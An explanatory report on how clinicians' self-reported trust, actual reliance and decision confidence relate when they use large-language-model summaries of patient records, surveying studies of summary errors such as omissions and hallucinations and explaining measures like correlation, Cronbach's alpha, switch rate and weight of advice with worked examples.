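# Calibrating trust in AI outputs: self-reported trust and reliance in clinical decision support

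## What do trust, reliance and confidence mean when a clinician uses AI?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient while the clinician makes the decision. A new form uses large language models, the programs that write the text in chatbots, to summarize a patient's record in a few paragraphs on request. Whether these summaries help the patient depends partly on their accuracy and partly on how clinicians use them. Research on how clinicians use them refers to trust, reliance and confidence, words that people tend to use interchangeably in everyday speech.

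For example, a physician is covering a colleague's ward for a night. A patient she has never met has a fever and signs of pneumonia. The patient's record is several hundred pages long, so she asks the hospital's language model for a summary. According to the summary, the patient has normal kidney function and no drug allergies. She prescribes a penicillin at the standard dose.

If a researcher later asked the clinician how far she trusts the summary tool, she might answer 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Her answer is self-reported trust, an attitude. She also accepted the tool's line about allergies without opening the record, which is reliance, a behaviour. Her decision confidence is how sure she is that penicillin was the right choice. It concerns her own final decision, regardless of what she thinks of the software.

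Trust, reliance and confidence can vary separately. Suppose the clinician rates her trust in the tool at 2 because it muddled a patient's dates last week, but acts on its summary anyway because eleven other patients are waiting. Her trust is low and her reliance is high. A colleague who rates the same tool at 6 might still check the allergies in the record, because he always does so before he prescribes. Confidence can also differ from reliance. She may accept every line of the summary but remain unsure of the treatment, because the patient's symptoms would also fit heart failure. Or she may ignore the summary and feel certain after talking to the patient's daughter.

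*The Daily Dose* (2026) reports an early evaluation of automatic patient summaries in a radiation oncology service. Staff felt better prepared with the summaries, particularly when covering for colleagues, but worried about occasional inaccuracies.

There is also some evidence that clinicians use AI while doubting it. In epocrates' *Survey* (2026) of 519 clinicians, about seven in ten used AI at work, and 89% of those users cited lack of trust as a problem. The company, which publishes a clinical reference app, said in its headline that clinicians use AI "but do not trust it". That slightly overstates the findings, because clinicians can call lack of trust a problem without distrusting the tools they use. Using a tool also does not necessarily mean relying on it. Mindy Lee, a pediatric endocrinologist quoted by the company, uses software that drafts her notes from her conversations with patients,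 and she reviews everything it generates.

### Trust as an attitude

The separation of attitude from behaviour comes from research on autopilots, ships and factories. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Both conditions hold on the night ward, because the physician cannot know whether the summary is complete and an error in it could harm the patient.

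When Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, the most widely used definition was a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. Some writers treated trust as the risky act itself. Lee and See rejected both definitions on practical grounds. People act on a machine's output for many reasons, including workload and doubt about their own skill, so if "trust" also means the act, researchers cannot ask how much of the act the attitude explains.

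They therefore treat trust as part of a chain, taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The physician believes that the tool has usually been right about allergies. This belief supports a favourable attitude towards the tool, which supports an intention to use the summary. What she then does also depends on whether she has time to check it that night. In their words, trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". For example, an operator may trust a machine and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on.

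Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) still quote this definition in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, which reports an experiment with 223 dermatologists. They define reliance as the actual use of the AI's recommendations. Following Sniezek and Van Swol, they define confidence as the belief "that a specific statement, opinion, or decision is the ...".

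The dermatologists' confidence in that experiment refers to their initial decision, before any advice. Decision confidence is different because it refers to the final decision, after the person has taken or refused the advice. People who are sure of their first answer tend to change it less when advice arrives, so high initial confidence should go with low reliance. Decision confidence, however, may well rise because the AI agreed. If a study reports "confidence" without saying when it was measured, the word could mean either.

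### Calibration

Lee and See wanted operators' trust in a machine to match what it can do, a match they call calibration. They draw it as a graph with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where it equals capability. The area above the diagonal is over-trust, and the area below is what they call distrust. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, apply the same scheme to language models but prefer the word "undertrust", because the loss on that side is that a useful tool goes unused.

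People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

A rating of 5 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular percentage of correct summaries, so a researcher must find a common scale for the two before placing a physician above or below the line on the graph.

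Over-reliance and under-reliance are the matching terms for behaviour. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect output. The physician over-relied if she prescribed from a summary that left out a penicillin allergy recorded eight years ago. Under-reliance means rejecting correct output. She under-relied if the summary was right about the allergies but she disregarded it and chose a second-best drug to be safe. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and keeping one's own judgement when it is wrong. Over-trust therefore does not always produce over-reliance, because a physician who trusts the tool far too much makes no error by following it when it happens to be right.

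### Trust in a system and trust in one output

The physician rated her trust in the tool as a whole at 5 out of 7, but her decision depended on a single summary. Suppose that 95 of every 100 summaries are free of serious error and that she believes exactly this. Her trust in the system is then perfectly calibrated. But if she can't tell which summaries contain serious errors and acts on all of them, she will still over-rely on the tool five times in every hundred.

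She lacks what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the system (allergies rather than doses, for example) or to a particular moment. They also note that, in research on trust between people, general trust and trust in a specific person are not reliably related. If the same holds for software, a questionnaire about "the system" may be a poor guide to how a clinician treats the summary on the screen.

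Even careful readers can find it hard to judge whether a particular AI output is correct. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a language model tool at Duke University's hospitals that searches and summarises one patient's record at a time. During testing, clinicians found that the model sometimes misread doses described in prose in a note and added them up wrongly. The result looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. Duke corrected the fault before any such text reached a patient's chart.

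Reported trust can also depend on the stakes. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people from the general public, and about one in nine described adjusting their trust to the situation. One participant trusted ChatGPT fully where an error would not matter, and at "more like 70-80%" where the answer had to be correct. The stakes alone do not make a model less accurate, though important questions may also be harder. It seems at least as likely that the participant was describing how readily he or she would act on the answer, which is an intention and not an attitude in Lee and See's sense. Clinicians who fill in a trust scale may also be reporting how readily they would act on an answer.

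### Summaries, recommendations and risk scores

Clinical decision support is a broad term. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator, repeats a 2014 list that includes alerts and reminders, clinical guidelines, order sets, diagnostic support, and "focused patient data reports and summaries". The term does not cover software that only displays or prints the record.

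A summary describes what is in the record. It can fail by stating something false or by leaving something out, and in principle the clinician can check it against the record. A recommendation suggests what to do. One of the FDA's examples is software that names an antibiotic for the clinician to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The record alone cannot show whether a recommendation is right, because that also depends on medical knowledge and the patient's wishes. A risk score gives a probability, such as the chance of dying within 90 days of a lung transplant. Testing a score requires the outcomes of many patients, because a patient with a 10% risk can die even if the score is accurate.

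Reliance therefore looks different for recommendations and summaries. With a recommendation, one can see whether the clinician adopted it. A summary may contain no advice to adopt, so relying on it means treating it as a sufficient account of the patient. The two categories also overlap. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, yet in 14.7% of tasks users asked it to evaluate or derive something. A summary that omits that a patient's kidneys are failing also makes the standard dose look right, even though it recommends nothing.

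Under US law, software for clinicians is exempt from medical device rules only if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet this condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. Scout makes checking quick by attaching a citation to each claim, but a physician with eleven patients waiting may still not open the citations.

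### How widely clinicians use language models

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Among those who answered the question about AI use, 72% reported at least one use in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The often-quoted figure of 81% also includes physicians who were unsure which AI uses their practice offers. The most common use was summarizing medical research, at 39%. Summarizing patients' charts rose from 12% to 28% over the two years, and help with diagnosis was at 17%. The survey asked about AI in general, so not every reported use involves a language model.

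Usage logs from OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinicians' medical questions, give a more detailed picture. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the platform's monthly active users in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Of their queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), an essay on the same study, adds that between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field, where clinicians are least able to judge an answer unaided. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence.

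Scout is closer to the night ward example because it works from the patient's own record. Over eleven months, 2,635 users gave it 80,465 tasks. Summarising made up 40.4% of all tasks and 50.6% of those from attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for a patient's care.

All of these figures measure use. They do not show how often clinicians acted on the output without checking it, or whether the output was right. Duke also surveyed 100 Scout users, who rated the tool's quality 4 out of 5 on average, but Yeh and colleagues did not link the answers to the logs, so these data cannot show whether the users who rated Scout highest also used it most. To find out, a researcher needs both measurements for each person and a way to express how closely they are related.

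### Correlation and shared variance

The relationship between two ratings is usually measured with the correlation coefficient, r, which ranges from −1 to 1. If each person's two ratings are plotted as a point, r is 1 when all the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and near 0 when there is no straight-line trend. Suppose five physicians read the same summary, decide on treatment, and then each rate their trust and decision confidence from 1 to 5.

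| Physician | Trust | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 |

Both averages are 3. For each physician, take the distance of the trust rating from 3 and the distance of the confidence rating from 3, and multiply the two. The products are 0, 2, 0, −1 and 4, and their sum is 5. The squared distances add up to 10 for trust and to 10 for confidence. The coefficient is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the two totals multiplied together:

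r = 5 / √(10 × 10) = 0.5

Squaring r gives the share of variance that the two measures have in common, here 0.25 or 25%. Variance measures spread using those squared distances. Guessing that every physician's confidence is 3 gives squared errors that add up to 10. Predicting confidence from the trust ratings with the best-fitting straight line lowers the total to 7.5, a quarter less. The share falls quickly as r gets smaller, so a correlation of 0.3 means 9% shared variance.

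Five people are far too few for a real study. With so few, chance alone would produce a coefficient at least this far from zero about four times in ten.

The coefficient also does not depend on the level of the ratings. If all five physicians had rated their trust two points higher, on a scale long enough to allow it, r would still be 0.5. The calculation does not include the summary's accuracy either, so r would be 0.5 whether the summary was accurate or had left out the allergy.

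## How can an AI summary mislead the clinician who reads it?

An AI summary can include statements that the patient's record doesn't support (hallucinations) or leave out important information (omissions). It can also attach a true fact to the wrong date, person or cause. Even if every sentence is true, the choice and order of facts can favour one decision over another. These faults arise at different stages of summarisation.

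### From record to summary

A patient's record can be longer than a model accepts at once, so some tools give the model only part of it. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for patients admitted with heart failure that used recent discharge summaries and notes from primary care and outpatient cardiology. A penicillin reaction recorded only in a dermatologist's notes would not reach such a model. If the notes it receives mention no allergies, the model may then falsely state that the patient has none.

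The model then picks out the relevant facts. Verma and colleagues gave it a list of what physicians need to know about heart failure, including past measurements of how well the heart pumps. At this step, the model can miss a fact, mistake an old value for the current one, or attribute a disease to the patient that her mother had. It can also copy an error already in the record. HLTH (2026) describes tests in which a patient was bleeding from an inflamed esophagus and several models repeated the unsafe advice to "drink cold milk" because it appeared in what looked like a hospital note.

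An AI summary can also connect facts incorrectly. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* gives an example from simulated primary care records. According to the AI summary, the patient's doctors had increased a diabetes drug "due to worsening control". They had in fact increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show worse control. Details of time and place can also be inconsistent. In *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions*, three evaluators compared histories of 20 children with orthopaedic problems and scored the model's histories lower than the human ones for consistency of time (4.8 against 5.5) and of place (4.3 against 5.2).

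Finally, the model writes one word or part of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the record and of what it has written so far, and a likely continuation may be false. Most consultation notes include a physical examination, for example, which may be why AI tools sometimes add one that didn't happen. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three products that draft notes from recorded conversations. Two of them wrote up physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

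Many tools do all of this in a single request, so nobody can see which step caused an error. Others work in stages, such as Stanford's MedAgentBrief, which writes a draft, refines it against later notes, and then checks it for unsupported claims. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports that this method scored higher for factual content than a single prompt with each of the models tested, but cost more.

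Omissions seem to be the most common fault in AI summaries, though the margin varies. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI summaries of patients' charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. It also cites an evaluation of emergency department summaries by GPT-4, an older model, in which 47% of the summaries contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations.

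### Two accurate summaries of one record

Suppose a woman of 72 comes into hospital with pneumonia in July 2026. The physician who admits her has never met her and has to decide, among other things, whether to restart apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots but makes bleeding more likely. The record contains these entries:

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Starts apixaban. |
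| March 2024 | Transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief blockage that often precedes a stroke, after she ran out of apixaban. |
| November 2025 | Fall at home, no injury. |
| January 2026 | Bleeding stomach ulcer while taking ibuprofen for her knee. Receives two units of blood. Doctors stop ibuprofen and apixaban. |
| April 2026 | Ulcer healed. Specialist suggests considering apixaban again. |
| June 2026 | Second fall, no injury. Mild anaemia. |

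One summary of this record could be:

> The patient is a 72-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation. She had a TIA in 2024 after running out of apixaban. Her doctors stopped apixaban in January 2026, when an ulcer bled while she was taking ibuprofen. They also stopped the ibuprofen, and the ulcer has since healed.

Another could be:

> The patient is a 72-year-old woman with mild anaemia and two falls in the past year. In January 2026 she needed two units of blood for a bleeding stomach ulcer. Her doctors then stopped apixaban, which she had been taking for atrial fibrillation.

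A physician will probably restart apixaban after reading the first summary and leave it off after reading the second. The full record arguably favours restarting it, because the likely cause of the bleeding has gone, but the falls deserve some thought. The second summary also omits the patient's earlier TIA, so a reader will leave out the two points that a TIA adds to a common score for stroke risk in atrial fibrillation.

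A fact-checker who compared each sentence with the record would pass both summaries, and linking every sentence to its source would not help because the links would all be correct. The summaries differ mostly in which facts they include, but order can matter even when the facts are the same. "She has fallen twice, but the ulcer has healed" sounds like a reason to restart the drug, while "The ulcer has healed, but she has fallen twice" sounds like a reason to wait.

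Physicians have noticed similar problems in real summaries. Hospitalists at Stanford who commented on AI drafts complained, among other things, that the drafts did not stress some of the included facts enough and did not fully convey competing diagnoses. KevinMD's *AI in clinical documentation the hidden risk of automation bias* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that clinicians ask fewer follow-up questions and consider fewer alternative diagnoses when an AI note reads as "settled" but the case is not. That is plausible, but the Stanford comments are about the text of the drafts and do not show that it changed anyone's decision.

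Clinicians, too, can turn doubt into certainty when they write notes. Fox and colleagues checked notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of consultations and found that this was one of the recurring faults. In one case, a doctor's "I think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

### Why a reader cannot see an omission

An omission is harder for a physician to catch than an invented fact. She can look up an invented fact if she doubts it, and a surprising one may prompt her to do so. But an omission leaves nothing on the page to doubt, so the second summary above reads the same whether the patient never had a TIA or had one that the model left out. To find the gap, the physician needs another source of information, such as the record, the patient or her own memory.

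Sometimes the text contains a clue. If a summary lists apixaban without a reason, an experienced reader will wonder why the patient takes it. But the second summary gives a reason, atrial fibrillation, so the drug would not lead anyone to the TIA.

Fox and colleagues' experiments with automatic checkers show that checking a summary can be hard even with the source at hand. The researchers made 495 pairs of consultation notes, each with one complete note and one containing a single fault. Language models then scored the notes against a transcript of the consultation. Counting a tie as half, the eight checker designs gave the faulty note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the fault was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Chance would give 50%. The researchers say this is because an omission "leaves no text to point at".

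The model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But the better of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. Before reading a summary, a clinician could similarly list what she needs to know. But she can only list the kinds of fact she expects, so her list may not include an unusual one.

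A clinician who wrote the notes can much more easily spot what a summary gets wrong or leaves out. The cardiologist who treated the TIA would probably notice at once that the second summary omits it. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) distinguishes clinicians who gave the care from those new to the patient. Clinicians who gave the care already have a picture of the patient and use a summary mainly to recall and communicate it. A newcomer has to build that picture from the summary while also judging whether the summary is right, and may struggle to tell a rare but true detail from an error.

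A summary can mislead even a clinician who knows the patient well, because he may fill in a missing fact from memory without noticing that the summary omits it. If he then signs the summary, the fact will still be missing for the next reader, who does not have his memory of the patient.

### Ratings by physicians who knew the patients

The Stanford pilot tested AI drafts of the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that narrates the patient's stay. For ten weeks, MedAgentBrief emailed drafts overnight to 11 hospitalists (physicians who specialize in hospital patients), who could use, edit or ignore them. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports 1,274 daily drafts for 384 discharges. The physicians used AI text in their final summaries in 57% of cases. This is a coarse measure of reliance, because a physician who kept one sentence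 counts the same as one who kept everything.

They also gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries, finding omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They rated 88% as having no potential for harm, so they must have considered at least half of the summaries with omissions harmless. They rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators later decided that the instruction in question posed no risk.

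epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), a synopsis of the paper that Grolleau and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open*, gives reasons for the gaps. Many of the missing items concerned events after the overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes. Others were details that the model had not treated as important.

Grolleau and colleagues reported that physicians could identify the omissions during review. But these were attending physicians on the ward, who could compare each draft with what they remembered. The finding may not hold for a colleague covering for one night, who could not make that comparison.

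Even the attending physicians may have missed many omissions. Lin and colleagues trained a program on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in the notes a physician would put in a summary. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind MedAgentBrief, summarize 25 stays, and the program listed important sentences that each summary did not cover. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten of these sentences per summary. An average of 5.6 per summary were confirmed as clinically meaningful omissions by at least one clinician. By comparison, physicians at Stanford reported omissions in only one summary in four.

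The two figures are not directly comparable. MedAgentBrief works in several stages, which may prevent some omissions. A reviewer who is shown a suggested omission with a short explanation may also agree more readily than one who has to notice it unaided. Still, a difference this large suggests that physicians overlook many omissions when they read a summary without such prompts.

The Stanford physicians' impressions of how much time the tool saved were also unreliable. About two thirds felt it saved time, and nearly a third put the saving at more than 15 minutes per summary. The measured savings were at most about three minutes and were not statistically significant.

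### Ratings by reviewers who saw only the summaries

The largest direct comparison of trust comes from a Dutch academic hospital. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) paired the physician's summary with an unedited GPT-4o summary for each of 292 patients discharged in one week of April 2025. Two clinicians from a pool of eight rated each pair without knowing which summary was which. They scored each summary's completeness, correctness and conciseness from 1 to 5 and answered yes or no to "Would you trust this discharge summary for routine clinical use?"

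| | Physician's summary | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers trusted it | 279 (95.5%) | 249 (85.3%) |
| One reviewer trusted it | 13 (4.5%) | 34 (11.6%) |
| Neither trusted it | 0 | 9 (3.1%) |
| Median completeness | 4.5 to 5 in half of cases, median 5.0 | 4 to 5 in half of cases, median 4.5 |
| Mean length | 204 words | 124 words |

Counting individual answers makes the gap look smaller. Reviewers said yes to 98% of the physicians' summaries and 91% of the model's. Correctness scores did not differ significantly, and the model scored higher for conciseness, so the lower trust may reflect missing information. It may also reflect style. In earlier work by the same group, clinicians could usually tell which summaries a model had written, so hiding authorship may not have fully worked.

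Twenty of the model's summaries scored 2 or less for completeness. Half of these lacked the clinical course, the main thing such a summary should contain, and nine lacked the management plan. Yet only nine summaries in the whole study were rejected by both reviewers, so at least 11 of the 20 were trusted by one or both of them.

The reviewers identified no hallucinations, but they did not have access to the full record, which weakens this evidence. They could notice a statement that was implausible or that contradicted the other summary in the pair, but they might well have missed a plausible invention. The pairing probably also helped them notice omissions, since one summary could include a fact that the other left out, but a clinician in routine practice has only one summary. Mehri and colleagues point out that recipients such as primary care physicians often read discharge summaries without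 the record, which makes the test realistic, but it also means that the answers measure how trustworthy a summary looks to a reader who cannot check it.

### A trial in which clinicians could check the sources

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested whether Duke's tool, with its citations, helps people who do not know the patient. They gave 20 clinicians and other staff the records of ten patients each, none of whom they already knew, with tasks such as preparing a case for a meeting of cancer specialists. Each participant did five cases with Scout and five with the ordinary record system, starting with one or the other at random. Senior physicians who knew the patients then scored the results from 0 to 10 without knowing which ones involved Scout.

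With Scout, the typical time per case fell from 9.7 to 6.0 minutes, completeness was 0.84 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.24), and accuracy and relevance were about the same. This is good evidence that clinicians new to a patient can work faster with such a tool without doing worse. But the researchers had told participants to verify their work, so the trial cannot show how often clinicians open the sources without being told to.

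Participants rated their own performance 4.8 points worse on a 100-point scale with Scout than without it, although the physicians who scored their work found it at least as good. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel more confident in information they have looked up themselves.

Automatic checks of 70 Scout outputs flagged 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies, but many of these may have been false alarms. The researchers reviewed 187 claims by hand. The checker had flagged 17 of them, but the record supported 11 of those. Two of the remaining six were true but lacked a proper citation. The real errors included outdated information that later notes contradicted. A citation might not reveal this kind of error, because the old note does contain the claim.

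In an experiment by Verma and colleagues, eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. For some patients they had only the record, and for others they also had a summary and could consult either. When they had a summary, they relied on it exclusively for 69.5% of the questions. The share varied with the subject, from 82.7% for past heart procedures to 27.6% for reasons not to give ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. Their answers were about as accurate when they used the summary (88.0%) as when they used only the record (86.4%). Both the summaries and the questions concerned heart failure, so the experiment could not show what happens when a summary leaves out an important fact about something else.

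### Errors that survive review

Hospitals generally assume that a clinician will catch the errors in an AI draft before anyone acts on it. *From authoring to editing*, an article on training doctors to use AI documentation tools, points out that studies of these tools in practice mostly measure time and workload, not whether clinicians catch the errors.

The amount of editing is a poor measure of a summary's quality. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, resident physicians revised summaries of 100 hospital admissions to meet a quality standard. They changed 31.5% of the average AI draft and 44.8% of the average physician-written draft, which the researchers took as a sign that the AI drafts were better. But according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, the senior physicians who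 reviewed the revised summaries flagged more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts. The residents may have edited the AI drafts less partly because the polished text gave them less reason to look for mistakes. If so, the lower amount of editing reflects over-reliance as well as quality.

Planting errors in a draft avoids this ambiguity, because the researchers know which errors a careful reader should find. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They missed omissions and false statements at about the same rate, which suggests that people, unlike the automatic checkers, do not have particular trouble with omissions. Reviewing messages to patients is a different task from reviewing summaries of long records, so the result may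 not carry over, but it does show that physicians can miss a false statement even when it is in front of them.

In interviews for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, most physicians described their approach to AI-drafted notes as "trust but verify", though some admitted they probably trusted the tool more than they should. One assumed that it had accurately recorded consultations in languages the physician did not speak.

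## How are trust, reliance and confidence measured?

A physician who says she trusts an AI tool too much is assessing herself. To check that assessment, a researcher needs to measure her trust in the tool and her reliance on it, meaning what she does with its output. For some purposes, the researcher also needs to measure her confidence in her final decision. Researchers have to ask about trust and confidence, but they can observe reliance directly.

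### Questions about trust

The simplest measure is a single question. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) describes a 1992 experiment in which operators of a simulated pasteurization plant answered "Overall, how much do you trust the system?" after each trial. A single question takes seconds to answer, but researchers tend to write their own, which makes results hard to compare. Misreading the question also makes the whole score invalid.

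Questionnaires spread this risk over several questions. The most widely used is the Trust in Automation Scale, which *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested on modern AI. People rate 12 statements, such as "The system is reliable", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive", so researchers reverse those scores before averaging all 12. The statement "I am confident in the system" measures trust, even though it uses the word "confident".

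Researchers usually report a scale's internal consistency, which is how far people who give a high answer to one question also give high answers to the others. The common measure is Cronbach's alpha. If the answers to each question are about equally spread out, it is

α = k × m / (1 + (k − 1) × m)

where k is the number of questions and m is the average correlation between pairs of them. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, developed a scale with five questions about trust, which had an average correlation of 0.75. Alpha is therefore 3.75 / 4, or 0.94. With 12 questions, an average correlation of about 0.55 would give the same alpha, so a long scale can look consistent even if its questions are only loosely related.

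A high alpha also does not show that a scale measures trust, because five rewordings of "The screen looks pleasant" would probably have a high alpha too. McGrath and colleagues therefore tested whether scores change with the system's behaviour. Participants read about an AI assistant that had previously recommended either a good phone plan or a bad one. Average trust on the full scale was 5.1 for the good assistant and 3.5 for the bad one, compared with 5.2 and 2.7 on a short form with three statements.

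Trust scores also predicted whether people intended to follow the AI. In the first two of the four studies, statistical models that included trust explained at least 70% of the variance in intentions. But one of the statements about intention, "I would follow the system's recommendation", is close in meaning to "I can trust the system". Participants in these studies also never had to follow a recommendation.

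Kopka and colleagues did measure behaviour. They gave 385 members of the British public a description of someone's symptoms and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor within days or wait. Participants then read an AI's advice, chose again and filled in the questionnaires. Among the 146 whose first choice differed from the AI's, switching to the AI's choice correlated at 0.24 with the general scale and at 0.35 with the new one. The new scale has statements such as "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice". The scales accounted for about 6% and 12% of the variance in switching, far less than for intentions. The new scale's advantage is uncertain, because the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.09 to 0.39 and 0.20 to 0.49). Participants also filled in the questionnaires just after their final choice, so some may have reported trust that matched it.

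None of these tests involved clinicians. Reshetnikov, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) write in *Development and Validation of the ATRAI Questionnaire* that earlier research on physicians' attitudes to language models relied on unvalidated questionnaires.

### The timing of the question

Before first using a tool, a clinician can report only what she expects of it. Her expectations may reflect the tool's reputation or her general readiness to trust machines, and may have little to do with her later behaviour. In Kopka and colleagues' study, the correlation between general propensity to trust technology and switching was only 0.07.

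Suppose a physician reads ten summaries and notices that the fourth has left out a penicillin allergy. She might rate her trust at 5 out of 7 beforehand and after each of the first three summaries, at 2 after the fourth, and at 4 by the end. A researcher who asked only before and after would record the decline from 5 to 4 but miss the fall to 2. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, a 2021 study, tracked trust through 40 rounds of a memory test with an automated aid and added two questionnaires at the end. Researchers can also let people change their rating at any time, which ties a change in trust more closely to the event that caused it.

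But frequent questions can affect what they measure. McGrath and colleagues note that answering 12 questions interrupts the work and may influence it, so researchers usually give the full scale only at the end. Even one question after every summary might remind a physician to check more carefully than she otherwise would.

### Five measures of reliance

To find out whether advice changed a decision, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided without it. In most experiments, participants therefore make a first decision, see the AI's advice and then make a final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, 20 of which used this sequence.

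Suppose a physician works through 20 written cases of patients with a cough and fever. For each patient, she estimates the chance of bacterial pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics if her estimate is at least 50%. She then sees the AI's estimate and can revise her own. Specialists have already agreed on the right decision for each case.

| First decision | AI's advice | Final decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
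| Right | Right | Right | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Right (she switches) | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (she keeps her decision) | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right (she keeps her decision) | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (she switches) | 1 |

Suppose the AI's estimate equals hers in the 12 cases where they agree. In the other eight, her initial estimate is 30% and the AI's is 80%. She revises her estimate to 60% when she switches her decision and to 40% when she keeps it.

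| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the AI's advice / all decisions | 16 / 20 = 80% |
| Switch rate | Switches to the AI's advice / cases of initial disagreement | 4 / 8 = 50% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to the right answer / cases where she was first wrong and the AI right | 3 / 5 = 60% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right answers kept / cases where she was first right and the AI wrong | 2 / 3 = 67% |
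| Weight of advice | (Final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate) | 0.4 on average |

The weight of advice is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. Here it is (60 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.6 when she switches and (40 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.2 when she does not, so it captures the AI's influence even when she keeps her decision. It cannot be calculated for the 12 cases of agreement, because the denominator would be zero. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula in this form, but Raees and Papangelis's appendix inverts the fraction.

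The agreement rate of 80% makes the physician look much more reliant on the AI than she is, because in 12 of the 16 matching cases she had already reached the AI's answer by herself. A colleague who made the same first decisions and never looked at the advice would still agree with the AI in 60% of cases. If a clinician and an AI are each right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, they will agree at least 90% of the time, even if the clinician never relies on the AI.

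The switch rate avoids this problem but does not distinguish between good and bad switches. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) introduced relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) to separate them. Accuracy alone can hide the difference. The physician gets 16 of the 20 cases right after seeing the advice, up from 14, but a colleague who adopted every recommendation would also get 16 right, with a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero.

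RAIR and RSR do not show directly whether a person follows the AI too often or can't tell good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the losses from these two problems by comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker. A rough version of this idea is to compare the physician with chance. If she had switched in four of the eight disagreements at random, she would have been right in four of the eight on average. She was right in five, so she may have had some ability to tell which advice was good, but with eight cases this could easily be luck.

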